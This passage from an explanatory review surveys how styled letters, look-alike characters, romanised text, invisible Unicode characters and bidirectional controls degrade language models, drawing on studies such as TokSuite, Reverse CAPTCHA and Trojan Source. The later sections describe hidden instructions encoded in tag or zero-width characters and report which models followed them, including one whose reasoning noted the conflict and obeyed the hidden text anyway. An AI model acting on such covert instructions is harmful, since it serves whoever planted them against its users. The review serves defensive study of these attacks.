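| Superscript and subscript | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Double-struck | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Enclosed | 0.19 | 0.70 |

XGLM's tokenizer, the only one of the fourteen that applies NFKC, converts a full-width question to plain letters before splitting it into tokens, so the model receives the same input as for the ordinary question. The other tokenizers process the styled letters without converting them. Some have separate tokens for certain styled letters, but their models still failed often.

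If NFKC restored every question perfectly, XGLM's drop would be zero. The largest remaining drop is for enclosed letters, probably because this group includes single characters that show a letter in parentheses. NFKC turns each of these into an opening bracket, the plain letter and a closing bracket, and the brackets between letters prevent the tokenizer from forming the usual words.

XGLM's model might have done well for some other reason, since the fourteen tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size, method and training text. Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute most differences to a single property. But they also altered the questions in six ways that NFKC can't undo, including upside-down letters, added accents, and spaces or hyphens between letters. XGLM's model did worst on these, with an average drop of 0.53, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 for the others. Its drop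 for upside-down letters was 0.87, which means it gave fewer correct answers than guessing would. Its advantage appears only where NFKC changes the text, so NFKC is very probably the cause. A direct test would be to train the same tokenizer with and without NFKC.

NFKC should help just as much if a program applies it before the text reaches a tokenizer that lacks it. But NFKC also removes distinctions that a question may need. On science questions with Unicode formatting, XGLM's model had the largest drop of the fourteen models, 0.27 against an average of 0.19, though its tokenizer also collapses spaces and line breaks, which may matter in a formula or diagram.

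### Letters from another script

In a different set of English questions, Altıntaş and colleagues replaced Latin letters with look-alikes from other scripts, such as Cyrillic о for Latin o. The average drop in accuracy was only 0.11, so a model that answered 95 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly would still answer about 85 per cent of the altered ones correctly. The drop ranged from 0.03 for the XGLM and Phi-3 tokenizers to 0.28 for Aya's.

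NFKC can't explain XGLM's good result here, because it leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged. Phi-3's tokenizer applies no normalisation at all and did equally well.

Look-alikes cause much less damage than styled letters, probably because they leave more of the question intact. Only some Latin letters have a close double in another script, so many words stay unchanged, while styling can change every letter. The models had little opportunity to learn Cyrillic because their training text came from English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish collections, so they presumably relied on the unchanged words. In an easy question, "capital" and "France" are enough to favour "Paris" even if a word or two around them is altered.

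The two tests differ in how many letters they change as well as in which characters they use, so their results do not show that Cyrillic letters are six times less harmful than full-width ones. A single look-alike in the word that determines the answer could also do more damage than several elsewhere.

Farsi typed on an Arabic keyboard caused an average drop of 0.43, about four times that for English look-alikes, without any change of script. Farsi and Arabic share the Arabic script, but their keyboards produce different code points for some letters that look the same or nearly the same, and a standard Arabic keyboard lacks a few Farsi letters. The altered text therefore contains both confusable characters and misspellings. The mixed-script test would pass it because every letter is Arabic.

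### Romanised text

Many people write Chinese or Farsi in Latin letters because they have only an English keyboard. Altıntaş and colleagues wrote the Chinese questions and choices in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin, and the Farsi questions in "Finglish", an informal Latin spelling used online. The average drops were 0.60 for Chinese and 0.55 for Farsi, almost as large as those for styled letters.

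The table compares these results with other changes of keyboard or writing system. Its last column follows from the Unicode definitions.

| Alteration | Mean drop | Mixed-script test |
|---|---|---|
| English with some look-alike letters | 0.11 | flags |
| Chinese in traditional instead of simplified characters | 0.11 | passes |
| Turkish typed on an English keyboard | 0.16 | passes |
| Farsi typed on an Arabic keyboard | 0.43 | passes |
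| Chinese in Pinyin with tone marks | 0.49 | passes |
| Farsi in Latin letters | 0.55 | passes |
| Chinese in Pinyin without tone marks | 0.60 | passes |

The mixed-script test can flag only one of these seven alterations, and that one is among the least harmful to accuracy. The most harmful ones consist of ordinary text that honest users type every day, so a detector for look-alike letters would hardly help these users.

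Romanised text causes trouble for a different reason than styled text. Pinyin without tone marks consists of plain ASCII letters, which every tokenizer in the suite can represent. But a model learns about the Chinese word for "water" from the Chinese character, and seldom sees the word written as *shui* in training. Altıntaş and colleagues put spaces between the syllables, hoping to make them easier to separate, but the average drop was slightly smaller without the spaces, at 0.53.

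No Unicode normalisation form can repair this. A program would have to convert the text back to the original script, and because many Chinese characters share the same Pinyin spelling, it would need to use the context to choose the right ones.

### Models that read bytes

ByT5 has mixed results in the suite, although its byte-level design seems well suited to altered letters because it has no word tokens for them to break.

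| Alteration | ByT5 | Mean of all fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| English look-alike letters | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| English spelling mistakes | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Chinese in Pinyin without tone marks | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Farsi in Latin letters | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Six styles that NFKC can undo | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Upside-down letters | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Byte-level input helped when a few letters changed but hardly at all when most of them did. Replacing one letter with a Cyrillic one leaves the word's other bytes intact, but writing the whole word in full-width letters changes every byte. To connect the full-width word with the plain one, the model needs enough full-width text in its training data, just as a model with word tokens would.

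All fourteen models were trained on the same number of tokens, but a byte-level token covers very little text, so ByT5's model was trained on only about 100 gigabytes, compared with 477 for XGLM's. This disadvantage may hide part of the benefit. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on identical text to check whether such differences matter, and the drops barely changed, but they did not retrain ByT5's.

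Newer byte-level designs did not do consistently better. The Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo both read bytes and learn to group them into larger units during training. A released one-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer had a drop of 0.61 on styled English text. Bolmo's two versions had smaller drops, 0.28 and 0.41. However, the smaller version answered only 65 per cent of the ordinary English questions correctly, and it lost more with typing errors and similar noise than any of the fourteen controlled models.

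Another option is to keep an existing model and calculate its predictions byte by byte. Altıntaş and colleagues applied a published method for this to their model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer, and its relative drop in accuracy on styled text shrank from 0.57 to 0.35. But its accuracy on ordinary English questions also fell, from 0.98 to 0.78. These figures imply that accuracy on styled text rose from about 0.42 to 0.51, a smaller gain than the change in relative drop suggests. The calculation also took hours instead of minutes for 40 questions.

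### Larger models and more training

One-billion-parameter models are small by current standards, but a model with about 7 billion parameters was just as vulnerable to styled text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 version at about 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on clean text rose with size from 0.78 to 0.93, but the drops on styled text were 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60. The drop from typing errors and similar noise in English did shrink with size, from 0.20 to 0.09.

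Released models had much more training, in some cases trillions of tokens instead of about 100 billion, and many of them did better on styled text.

| Released model | Drop on styled text | Same tokenizer in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.30 | 0.57 |
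| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude from their comparisons overall that the tokenizer's design matters more for robustness than size or training. For styled letters this seems too strong. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has the same tokenizer as its counterpart in the suite, yet its drop is only about half as large. Results for the controlled 7-billion-parameter model show that more parameters alone don't produce this improvement, so the extra training text is the more likely cause, perhaps together with size. But none of the larger released models came near the drop of 0.11 that a one-billion-parameter model achieved with NFKC, which takes almost no computation.

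The fourteen models are also base models, trained only to continue text. A chatbot has further training in following instructions and can write out its reasoning before it answers. A longer prompt may give it more context for recovering damaged words, but may also contain more of them. Tests with short multiple-choice questions can't show which effect is stronger.

### Characters chosen to cause errors

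The *TokSuite* questions, written by native speakers, imitate ordinary accidents. An attacker can try many changes and keep the most damaging one, so a deliberate attack can do more harm than the average loss from accidents suggests.

The best-known early attack of this kind is *Bad Characters* (2021), by Nicholas Boucher and colleagues. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), they replaced letters with look-alikes and inserted invisible characters, direction controls and deletion controls. Using only the target model's outputs, a search program selected a limited number of changes that lowered the model's score for the correct answer. *Fact-Saboteurs* used the same approach against an automatic fact-checker based on BERT, an older Google language model. The search often altered words essential to a claim, such as names and main verbs. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applied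 the same four kinds of change to program code to test how well GPT models understood it.

Those early results don't transfer directly to current models. The BERT-type systems turned characters outside their vocabulary into "unknown" tokens or the wrong word pieces, whereas a tokenizer with byte fallback encodes such characters as bytes, so the model at least receives the information.

In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to create homework questions that students could read but current chatbots would answer incorrectly. Their main experiment tested ChatGPT and Gemini (versions not named) on 69 text-only questions from a course in discrete mathematics, which covers logic, proofs and counting.

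Replacing characters alone mostly failed to stop the chatbots from answering correctly. They still did so when nearly every character of a textbook question was changed and even people found it hard to read, probably because the question was in their training data. Another test supports this explanation by removing the word "rational" from a textbook exercise, which asks for a proof that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational. Without that word the statement is false, since the square root of 2 times itself is 2, but the chatbots put the word back and proved the original statement.

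Alexander and colleagues therefore also reworded questions, for example by changing a number, before they altered any characters. One textbook problem starts with an 8-gallon jug of water. They changed this to "6-gallon", with a look-alike character in place of the 6, and Gemini solved the problem for 8 gallons. In another case, ChatGPT wrote that some symbols had not displayed correctly and then solved the standard version of the question.

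Alexander and colleagues found a failure for every question, after an average of 1.54 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.67 with Gemini, and changed about three characters each time. They kept trying until a chatbot failed, so the number of attempts measures how quickly they found a failure, not how often a chatbot would fail on altered text. They report no comparison with the reworded questions in ordinary characters, so some of the failures may come from the rewording. For both chatbots, the smallest number of changed characters was zero, which suggests that at least one question needed no altered letters to produce a failure.

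Some failures are also mild. In a version of the textbook proof with an added factor of 7, ChatGPT ignored the 7 and proved the result without it. The conclusion that the product is irrational is the same in both versions.

The study shows that a chatbot can fill in a damaged character from memory and end up with a different question from the one on the screen. A damaged word in a familiar sentence is usually easy to restore, but a damaged number is not, because many other numbers would fit equally well. Honest users also face this risk if a price or dose in a copied document contains an unusual digit.

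### Evidence from frontier models

The closest measurements on a named 2026 frontier model are of typing errors rather than look-alike characters. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one typing error in one of every ten words and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics. In one version they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and in another they swapped two adjacent letters. The table shows the relative drops in accuracy, calculated from the accuracies they reported.

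| Model | Clean accuracy | Neighbouring key | Drop | Swapped letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.10 | 0.858 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 0.905 | 0.758 | 0.16 | 0.818 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.869 | 0.732 | 0.16 | 0.702 | 0.19 |

GPT-5.4's performance dropped more when it reasoned at length before answering. This may be surprising, since the extra reasoning gives a model time to detect and correct a misspelling.

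Zhu and colleagues also examined how altered letters cause errors. Adding harmless fillers such as "um" made the prompts longer but hardly changed accuracy. Across 4,160 examples, correct answers were more likely to become wrong when an alteration broke up more tokens, even after the researchers accounted for the added length. When they reduced a model's attention to the broken pieces (the weight it gave them when processing the rest of the text), accuracy fell, by as much as 0.31 on school mathematics problems. The models apparently use the pieces to reconstruct the intended word, which fits the small losses from look-alikes in the *TokSuite* tests.

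The direct comparison of length and breakage is less convincing. On 500 mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.694 with clean text, 0.662 with harmless padding and 0.642 with wrong keys, so padding alone lowered accuracy by more than half as much as wrong keys did. Swapped letters broke up as many tokens as wrong keys, but the model scored 0.682 with them, higher than with padding. In the main experiment, wrong keys had lowered the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark much further, from 0.698 to 0.518.

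Typing errors and look-alikes can also affect a model differently. A wrong key produces a visible misspelling and may even produce a different word. A Cyrillic а in an English word has only one likely reading, and a model trained on enough such words could learn to treat it as a Latin a. GPT-5.4's losses from typing errors therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on the losses from look-alikes.

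Other recent tests are less closely related. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped with rearranged mathematics problems, but the problems used ordinary characters and came with instructions for undoing the changes. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) alters the characters themselves, in Chinese text, but it tests twelve models on moderating the text, not on answering questions about it.

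## Experiments with invisible characters

Invisible characters can act as noise that makes the visible text harder to process, or they can carry hidden instructions. These effects need separate experiments, because a model that copes well with noise may still follow hidden instructions, and a model that ignores hidden instructions may be unable to decode them.

### Three classes of invisible character

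Zero-width characters mark where a line may break or whether neighbouring letters should join. Unicode's 256 variation selectors each follow another character and select a particular form of it, such as the coloured version of a symbol instead of the plain one. Tag characters originally recorded the language of a text and now appear mainly in a few flag emoji. All of these characters have legitimate uses, so finding one in a prompt doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with it.

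Some characters are invisible only in certain programs. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters. These include the zero-width and tag characters but not the variation selectors. Only 130 left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file. The others produced a visible mark or changed the layout, and some of the 130 may still be visible in certain browsers or editors.

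### Noise after every letter

In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of noise on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They inserted one, two or three randomly chosen variation selectors after every character of the problems, including spaces. The problems look the same on screen. The request to solve them came first in the prompt and had no added characters.

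The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

| Model | Clean text | One selector per character | Three per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

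With two selectors per character, Qwen3-30B in thinking mode solved 7.0 per cent of the GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved most of them even with three selectors per character, when three quarters of the characters it received were noise. GSM8K has no answer choices, so a model gains almost nothing by guessing. However, the problems have been public since 2021, and a model may recognise some of them from fragments, as the chatbots tested by Alexander and colleagues seem to have done with textbook questions.

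The gap between Llama and the other models may be partly an artefact of the language used for the instructions. Zhuo and colleagues instructed DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese and Llama in English, although the problems were in English for every model.

### Broken words or unwanted characters

Inserting a variation selector after each letter splits words into single-letter tokens and adds meaningless tokens. To measure the effect of the splitting alone, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models problems without selectors in which every character was its own token.

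| Model | Ordinary tokens | One token per character, no noise | One selector per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 10.0 |

With one selector added per character, Qwen3-32B lost 42 percentage points of accuracy, and fragmentation alone accounts for fewer than 3. The added characters therefore cause nearly all the loss in these models. Smaller models depend much more on whole words. Splitting text into single-character tokens, without any noise, reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B from 82.8 to 69.6 per cent and that of Qwen3-0.6B from 58.9 to 24.0 per cent.

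Larger models seem to reassemble the words internally. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gives this explanation, based on three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues collected responses that fit this explanation. When Qwen3-30B repeated a noisy "the", it produced the single token for the word, not the letters one by one.

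The control doesn't show why the added characters do so much harm. One possible reason is that they increase the number of tokens in the prompt. UTF-8 stores a variation selector in three or four bytes, so a tokenizer that has no token for it may need up to four tokens to represent it. A five-letter word then takes five tokens in the control but as many as 25 with a selector after each letter.

Two further experiments suggest that the amount and variety of noise both matter. In one, Zhuo and colleagues put a story about an arcade game before each problem and added one selector per character to the whole text. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4 per cent without the story to 5.2 per cent with the longest version. Without the selectors, the longest story made almost no difference. Ordinary documents are longer than school mathematics problems, so the same density of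 noise could do more harm in them.

In the other experiment, they varied how many different selectors they used. The same model solved 67.1 per cent of the problems when every inserted character was the same selector, but 2.2 per cent when they drew from all 256. Both tests presumably used three selectors per character. A uniform pattern is probably easier for a model to ignore, but part of the difference could come from length, because a tokenizer may need fewer tokens for a common selector than for a rare one.

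Visible noise can reduce accuracy more than invisible characters do. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter A after every character, accuracy dropped to 3.2 per cent, lower than when they inserted two As. The tokenizer had merged many of the single As with neighbouring letters, so the original letters no longer had their own tokens. When the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, accuracy was no longer lower with one A than with two.

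### Asking for a clean copy first

A model might do better if it wrote out a clean copy of the problem before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues tried two prompts to get Qwen3-30B to do this. In one, they warned the model that the text contained many meaningless invisible characters and asked it to remove them first. In the other, they included a worked example. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in non-thinking mode.

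| Selectors per character | No help | Instruction | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43.4 | 66.0 | 78.8 |
| Two | 4.7 | 9.5 | 20.8 |
| Three | 2.6 | 3.1 | 8.5 |

(The paper's text gives 57.5, 72.8 and 78.8 per cent for one selector and attributes them to the thinking mode. It apparently mixes figures from the two modes.)

The example and the instruction both helped a lot when noise was light but little when it was heavy. With one selector, the example raised Llama3.1-70B's accuracy from 10.0 to 50.8 per cent, while the instruction raised it only to 16.2 per cent.

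Without help, Qwen3-30B copied the problem out correctly in 22.4 per cent of its responses, and about 93 per cent of these ended with the right answer. In another 44.9 per cent, the copy contained mistakes or gaps, and only about 28 per cent of these ended correctly. One faulty copy turned a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre into a robot that takes two balls. The instruction raised the share of correct copies to 82.2 per cent. The main obstacle therefore seems to be recovering the text rather than the arithmetic, although easier problems may also be easier to copy. Qwen3-30B itself sorted the responses into these groups, so the shares are approximate.

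Removing the invisible characters before tokenization would avoid this problem but could damage text that depends on them.

### Lighter noise and a smaller model

Real text rarely has a variation selector after every letter. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested zero-width characters in questions that imitate ordinary input. On average, these caused a relative drop in accuracy of 0.24 in Farsi and no drop in Chinese (−0.01). Farsi spelling uses a zero-width character between some letters, which may explain why the models were more sensitive to such characters in Farsi.

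A small model can lose much more. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options, for example to sort customer messages. It assigns a probability to each option in a single pass and generates no text, so it can't write out a clean copy first. A language model wrote and labelled the 566 test items, which had 3 to 12 options each.

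Inserting a zero-width space after every character made a fine-tuned version of Laya get 72 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong. The 28 per cent it still got right is close to the figure of about 22 per cent expected from random guessing. Inserting variation selectors after only 30 per cent of the characters made it get 54 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong.

The losses grew with the number of tokens. Laya can process only 512 tokens at a time, and the noise may have pushed part of the text past this limit. If so, some of the loss comes from missing text, which would be less of a problem for a chatbot with a much larger context window.

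Training on altered text helped much more against injected sentences than against character changes. Khan and P fine-tuned a version of the model on texts with injected sentences, neutral filler and character noise, including zero-width spaces. It followed 3 per cent of injected sentences of kinds it had not seen, compared with 33 per cent for a version given the same amount of extra training on unaltered text. Its losses from character changes fell only from 25 to 20 per cent.

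### Instructions that only the model receives

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) used invisible characters to encode instructions, rather than as noise, and tested whether models followed them. After the first word of each of 30 trivia questions, Graves inserted an invisible instruction to reply with a particular wrong answer. One version used zero-width characters and another used tag characters. An output counted as compliance only if it contained the specified wrong answer and not the correct one.

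The four test conditions gave the models different amounts of help. In one, the model received no hint. In another, the system prompt (the operator's instructions) identified the invisible characters and explained that they encoded an instruction. In the other two, the system prompt gave complete decoding rules, and the hidden instruction was neutral in one and worded like an attack in the other. Each of the five models was tested with and without a tool for running Python code. They produced 8,308 outputs, including some for questions with no hidden text.

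| Model | Compliance without code tool | Compliance with code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With the tool, a model can write a short program that decodes the characters exactly, so it no longer has to recognise them from its training. (The paper also has a ranking with lower figures, such as 47.4 per cent for Sonnet, under the label "tools ON". These seem to combine the outputs with and without the tool.)

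The percentages in the table are averages over all four hint conditions, and in three of them the model was told that hidden text was present. Without hints or tools, compliance was at most 1.1 per cent for every model. With tools but no hints, it ranged from 0 to 11 per cent. The highest rates, 98 to 100 per cent, occurred only with both tools and hints.

The high figures therefore measure whether a model can decode hidden text when told to look for it, not how often it would do so unprompted. A model that complies after such a hint may even be doing what it should, since its operator's instructions pointed to the message. Someone who controls only a web page or a document can't add a hint to the system prompt, although Graves notes that an attacker may control other parts of the context, such as a tool's description.

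For an agent that reads web pages and can run code, the most relevant result is the rate without hints, which was 0 to 11 per cent. Even a rate of a few per cent would matter if many agents read the same page. But the test used short trivia questions, which offer little reason to run code. An agent working on a programming task might inspect strange characters more often.

Graves doesn't report how often the models followed the same instructions in visible text. Without that comparison, a low score could mean that a model either couldn't decode the message or decoded it and ignored it. Only ignoring the message would still protect a system if the next version of the model were better at decoding.

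Average compliance was lower for hidden instructions that told the model to ignore everything before them than for neutral ones in Opus 4 (23.9 against 32.0 per cent) and GPT-5.2 (6.1 against 11.8 per cent), but higher in Sonnet 4 (59.6 against 43.7 per cent). These averages aren't directly comparable, because every attack came with complete decoding rules, while the neutral figures include prompts with partial hints or none. Compliance without hints was low, so Sonnet 4's average for neutral instructions with hints must have been above 60 per cent. The attack wording therefore probably didn't raise Sonnet 4's compliance, and it probably reduced compliance in Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 by more than these figures show.

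### Why the providers differ

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models responded to different invisible characters. With tools and hints about the hidden text, GPT-5.2 followed 69 to 70 per cent of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed 48 to 68 per cent of the instructions in zero-width characters and all of those in tag characters.

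Graves suggests that the tokenizers may be responsible. OpenAI's might keep zero-width characters as distinct tokens and merge tag characters, while Anthropic's might do the reverse. Graves did not inspect either company's tokenizer, so this is only a hypothesis. It may also be wrong about OpenAI, because GPT-4o's tokenizer, one of the fourteen in the *TokSuite* experiments, can represent any character as bytes, so tag characters should reach the model in some form.

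A filter that removes tag characters before they reach the tokenizer would produce the same result. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, infer that OpenAI uses one for GPT-5 in ChatGPT. This may not apply to Graves's tests, which used programming interfaces rather than chat products, because a company may filter one and not the other. Comparing the number of input tokens with and without the tag characters could help to settle this, since if the number doesn't change, they have probably been removed. Differences in training could also explain the result, because a model can decode these characters unaided only if it has learned what they stand for.

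### Tests on later models

Aiersilan and colleagues wanted to help teachers detect when students had pasted an assignment into a chatbot and handed in its reply. They used tag characters to hide instructions in the assignments, telling the chatbot to start with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a fixed code phrase. The prompts contained no hints. Each model received each of four assignments three times, twelve trials in all, on or before 31 July 2026.

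| Model | Trials in which the code phrase appeared |
|---|---|
| Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 | all |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | all |
| Gemini 1.5, 2 and 3.x Pro | all |
| Grok 4 Fast | all |
| Qwen3-235B | all |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, Codestral | fewer than half |
| GPT-5, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and Medium, Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout | none |

These results seem to contradict the near-zero rate that Graves found without hints, especially for Claude 4, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Graves's hidden instruction conflicted with the visible question, and an answer that included both the hidden and the correct reply didn't count as compliance. In the assignments, a chatbot could follow the hidden text and still complete the visible task. The hidden text in the assignments was also longer, which gives a model more context for decoding it, and it came at the end of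 the prompt by default. Neither paper tests these explanations, but the conflict with the visible question is probably the most important. The 1.1 per cent figure is therefore not a general limit on how often models follow hidden text without hints.

The table's ratings are also less certain than they look. A model that complied in twelve out of twelve independent trials could have a true compliance rate as low as 78 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and repeated runs of the same assignment are not fully independent. The ratings draw partly on company announcements and other people's reports, and they group several versions of a model together.

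Aiersilan and colleagues attribute the failures of Llama 3 and Llama 4 to tokenizers that lose the tag characters. This is doubtful at least for Llama 3, because the closely related Llama-3.2 tokenizer in *TokSuite* encodes unfamiliar characters as bytes. The models may receive the characters without having learned to interpret them. Aiersilan and colleagues give a similar explanation for Qwen2.5-72B, which received the hidden text but never acted on it. The newer Qwen3-235B always acted on it.

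On 5 August 2026, they tested newer models. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden text in all six of their trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested through its chat product, showed no sign of the hidden text, which fits the suspected filter. Claude Opus 5, also tested through its chat product, decoded the text but did not follow it, and instead warned the user that the message contained hidden instructions and summarised them.

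They also tested whether an extra visible instruction could protect the user. When the prompt told Grok 4.5 and the two Gemini models to ignore instructions in the pasted text or to treat that text only as data, the code phrase appeared in 4 of 51 trials. A formatting instruction that ruled out reminders and closing lines worked in all six trials with Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of six with Grok 4.5 and none with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one conversation, Grok's written reasoning mentioned the conflict between the visible and hidden instructions, and the model then followed the hidden ones.

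## Right-to-left and reversed text

Unicode has twelve invisible characters, called bidirectional controls, that change the order in which a screen shows the visible text around them. Text can also run from right to left on a screen because it is in Arabic or Hebrew, or because someone has stored its letters in reverse order. A language model receives different input in each case, but a person can't always tell the cases apart on the screen.

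### One word in three forms

The Hebrew word for a bank, בנק, is spelled bet, nun, qof. The table compares it with the English word inside a right-to-left override, one of the two strongest text-direction controls, and with the English word stored in reverse order.

| Text | Stored order | On screen, from the left | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew "bank" | bet, nun, qof | qof, nun, bet | D7 91, D7 A0, D7 A7 |
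| English "bank" in an override | override, b, a, n, k, end of override | knab | E2 80 AE, 62 61 6E 6B, E2 80 AC |
| English "bank" in reverse | k, n, a, b | knab | 6B 6E 61 62 |

ByT5's tokenizer makes one token from each byte, so the last column also lists its tokens. A tokenizer with larger units would probably need one to three tokens for the Hebrew word, depending on how much Hebrew its training text contained. In the second row, the letters of "bank" are adjacent and in order, so that tokenizer can probably use its ordinary token for the word and add a few for the controls. In the third row, the tokenizer has to build "knab" from other pieces, perhaps "kn" and "ab".

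A person reading a Hebrew word starts at the right and reads the letters in the same order as the model receives them. The same is true of numbers. The Unicode Consortium's *Writing Direction and Bidirectional Text FAQ* explains that Arabic and Hebrew put the most significant digit on the left, as English does, so the number 25 in a Hebrew sentence reaches the model as 2, then 5.

The two English rows look identical on screen, but the model receives "bank" in one and "knab" in the other. Brackets can reveal the difference because a display program mirrors them inside a right-to-left stretch. "(bank)" in an override therefore appears as "(knab)", whereas reversing its stored characters makes it appear as ")knab(".

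The display rules determine the orders in the table and UTF-8 determines the bytes, so only the guesses about larger tokens would need testing.

### How a program orders a line

The Unicode Consortium (2026) calls its ordering procedure the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm. In outline, a display program does the following for each paragraph.

1. Choose the paragraph's direction, often from its first letter. The paragraph starts at level 0 if it runs from left to right and at level 1 if it runs from right to left.
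2. Raise the level of any stretch that the controls mark off.
3. Adjust the levels by character type, so that an Arabic word in an English paragraph gets level 1 and an English word in an Arabic paragraph gets level 2.
4. Reverse each stretch at the highest level, then each stretch at the next level or above, and so on down to level 1.

In one of the Consortium's examples, again with capitals for Arabic letters, the computer stores "car MEANS CAR." with controls that mark it as right-to-left text. The word "car" gets level 2 and the rest gets level 1. The program first reverses "car", which gives "rac MEANS CAR.", and then reverses the whole stretch, which gives ".RAC SNAEM car". The English word reads normally because the program has reversed it twice. An override makes the program treat English letters as right-to-left. In an English paragraph they then get level 1, so the program reverses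 them only once and they appear backwards.

The twelve controls fall into five groups.

| Group | Code points | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | act like an invisible letter with a direction |
| Embeddings | U+202A, U+202B | treat the following text as a passage with its own direction |
| Overrides | U+202D, U+202E | force every following character into one direction |
| Isolates | U+2066, U+2067, U+2068 | like embeddings, but without disturbing the text around them |
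| Terminators | U+202C, U+2069 | end an embedding or override, or an isolate |

paultendo gives two ranges for these characters, U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069. A filter that used only these ranges would find nine of the twelve and miss the three marks, which can also move punctuation and numbers.

Legitimate software also inserts direction controls, so a control in a prompt may come from the application's own template. The Unicode Consortium recommends isolates when a program inserts text into a template that runs in the other direction. With the older embeddings, a price that follows an Arabic book title can appear before the title.

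### Misleading displays without any controls

The order on the screen can mislead a person even if the text contains no direction control characters. Suppose a line of code is stored as `x + TAV == 1`, where TAV stands for a variable with a Hebrew name. In a left-to-right paragraph, the equals signs and the digit become part of the Hebrew name's right-to-left stretch, so the screen shows `x + 1 == VAT`. A reader will think that the program adds 1 to x, when it adds the Hebrew variable. The Unicode Consortium suggests that code editors order each name and symbol separately to prevent this.

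The paragraph's direction also affects display order. If an Arabic question is stored before the words "in Arabic", the English words appear on the right in a left-to-right paragraph and on the left in a right-to-left one. Two reviewers with different settings can therefore see the same prompt in different orders. The model receives the stored order in both cases, and a scan for directional control characters finds nothing because the prompt contains none.

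### Trojan Source

In *Trojan Source*, a University of Cambridge paper, Boucher and Anderson used bidirectional controls to write program code that human reviewers would misread. They disclosed the problem in 2021. According to paultendo, it is CVE-2021-42574 in the public list of software vulnerabilities, and the related use of look-alike letters in code is CVE-2021-42694.

The attack relies on a difference between compilers and display programs. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, reads characters in their stored order and normally doesn't apply the display rules. Most programming languages allow almost any character in quoted text and in comments (notes for other programmers), so controls there cause no error. But a display program doesn't detect where a comment ends, so a control inside the comment can move the code next to it. The reviewer then sees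 valid code with a different meaning from the code the compiler reads. For example, a security check may appear to be part of the program when it is really inside a comment, which the compiler ignores.

Boucher and Anderson made working examples in twelve languages, including C, Java and Python. Of these, only the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, already had a partial defence. It rejected overrides and embeddings but accepted isolates, so the example still worked. A prompt filter with an incomplete list of controls could fail for the same reason.

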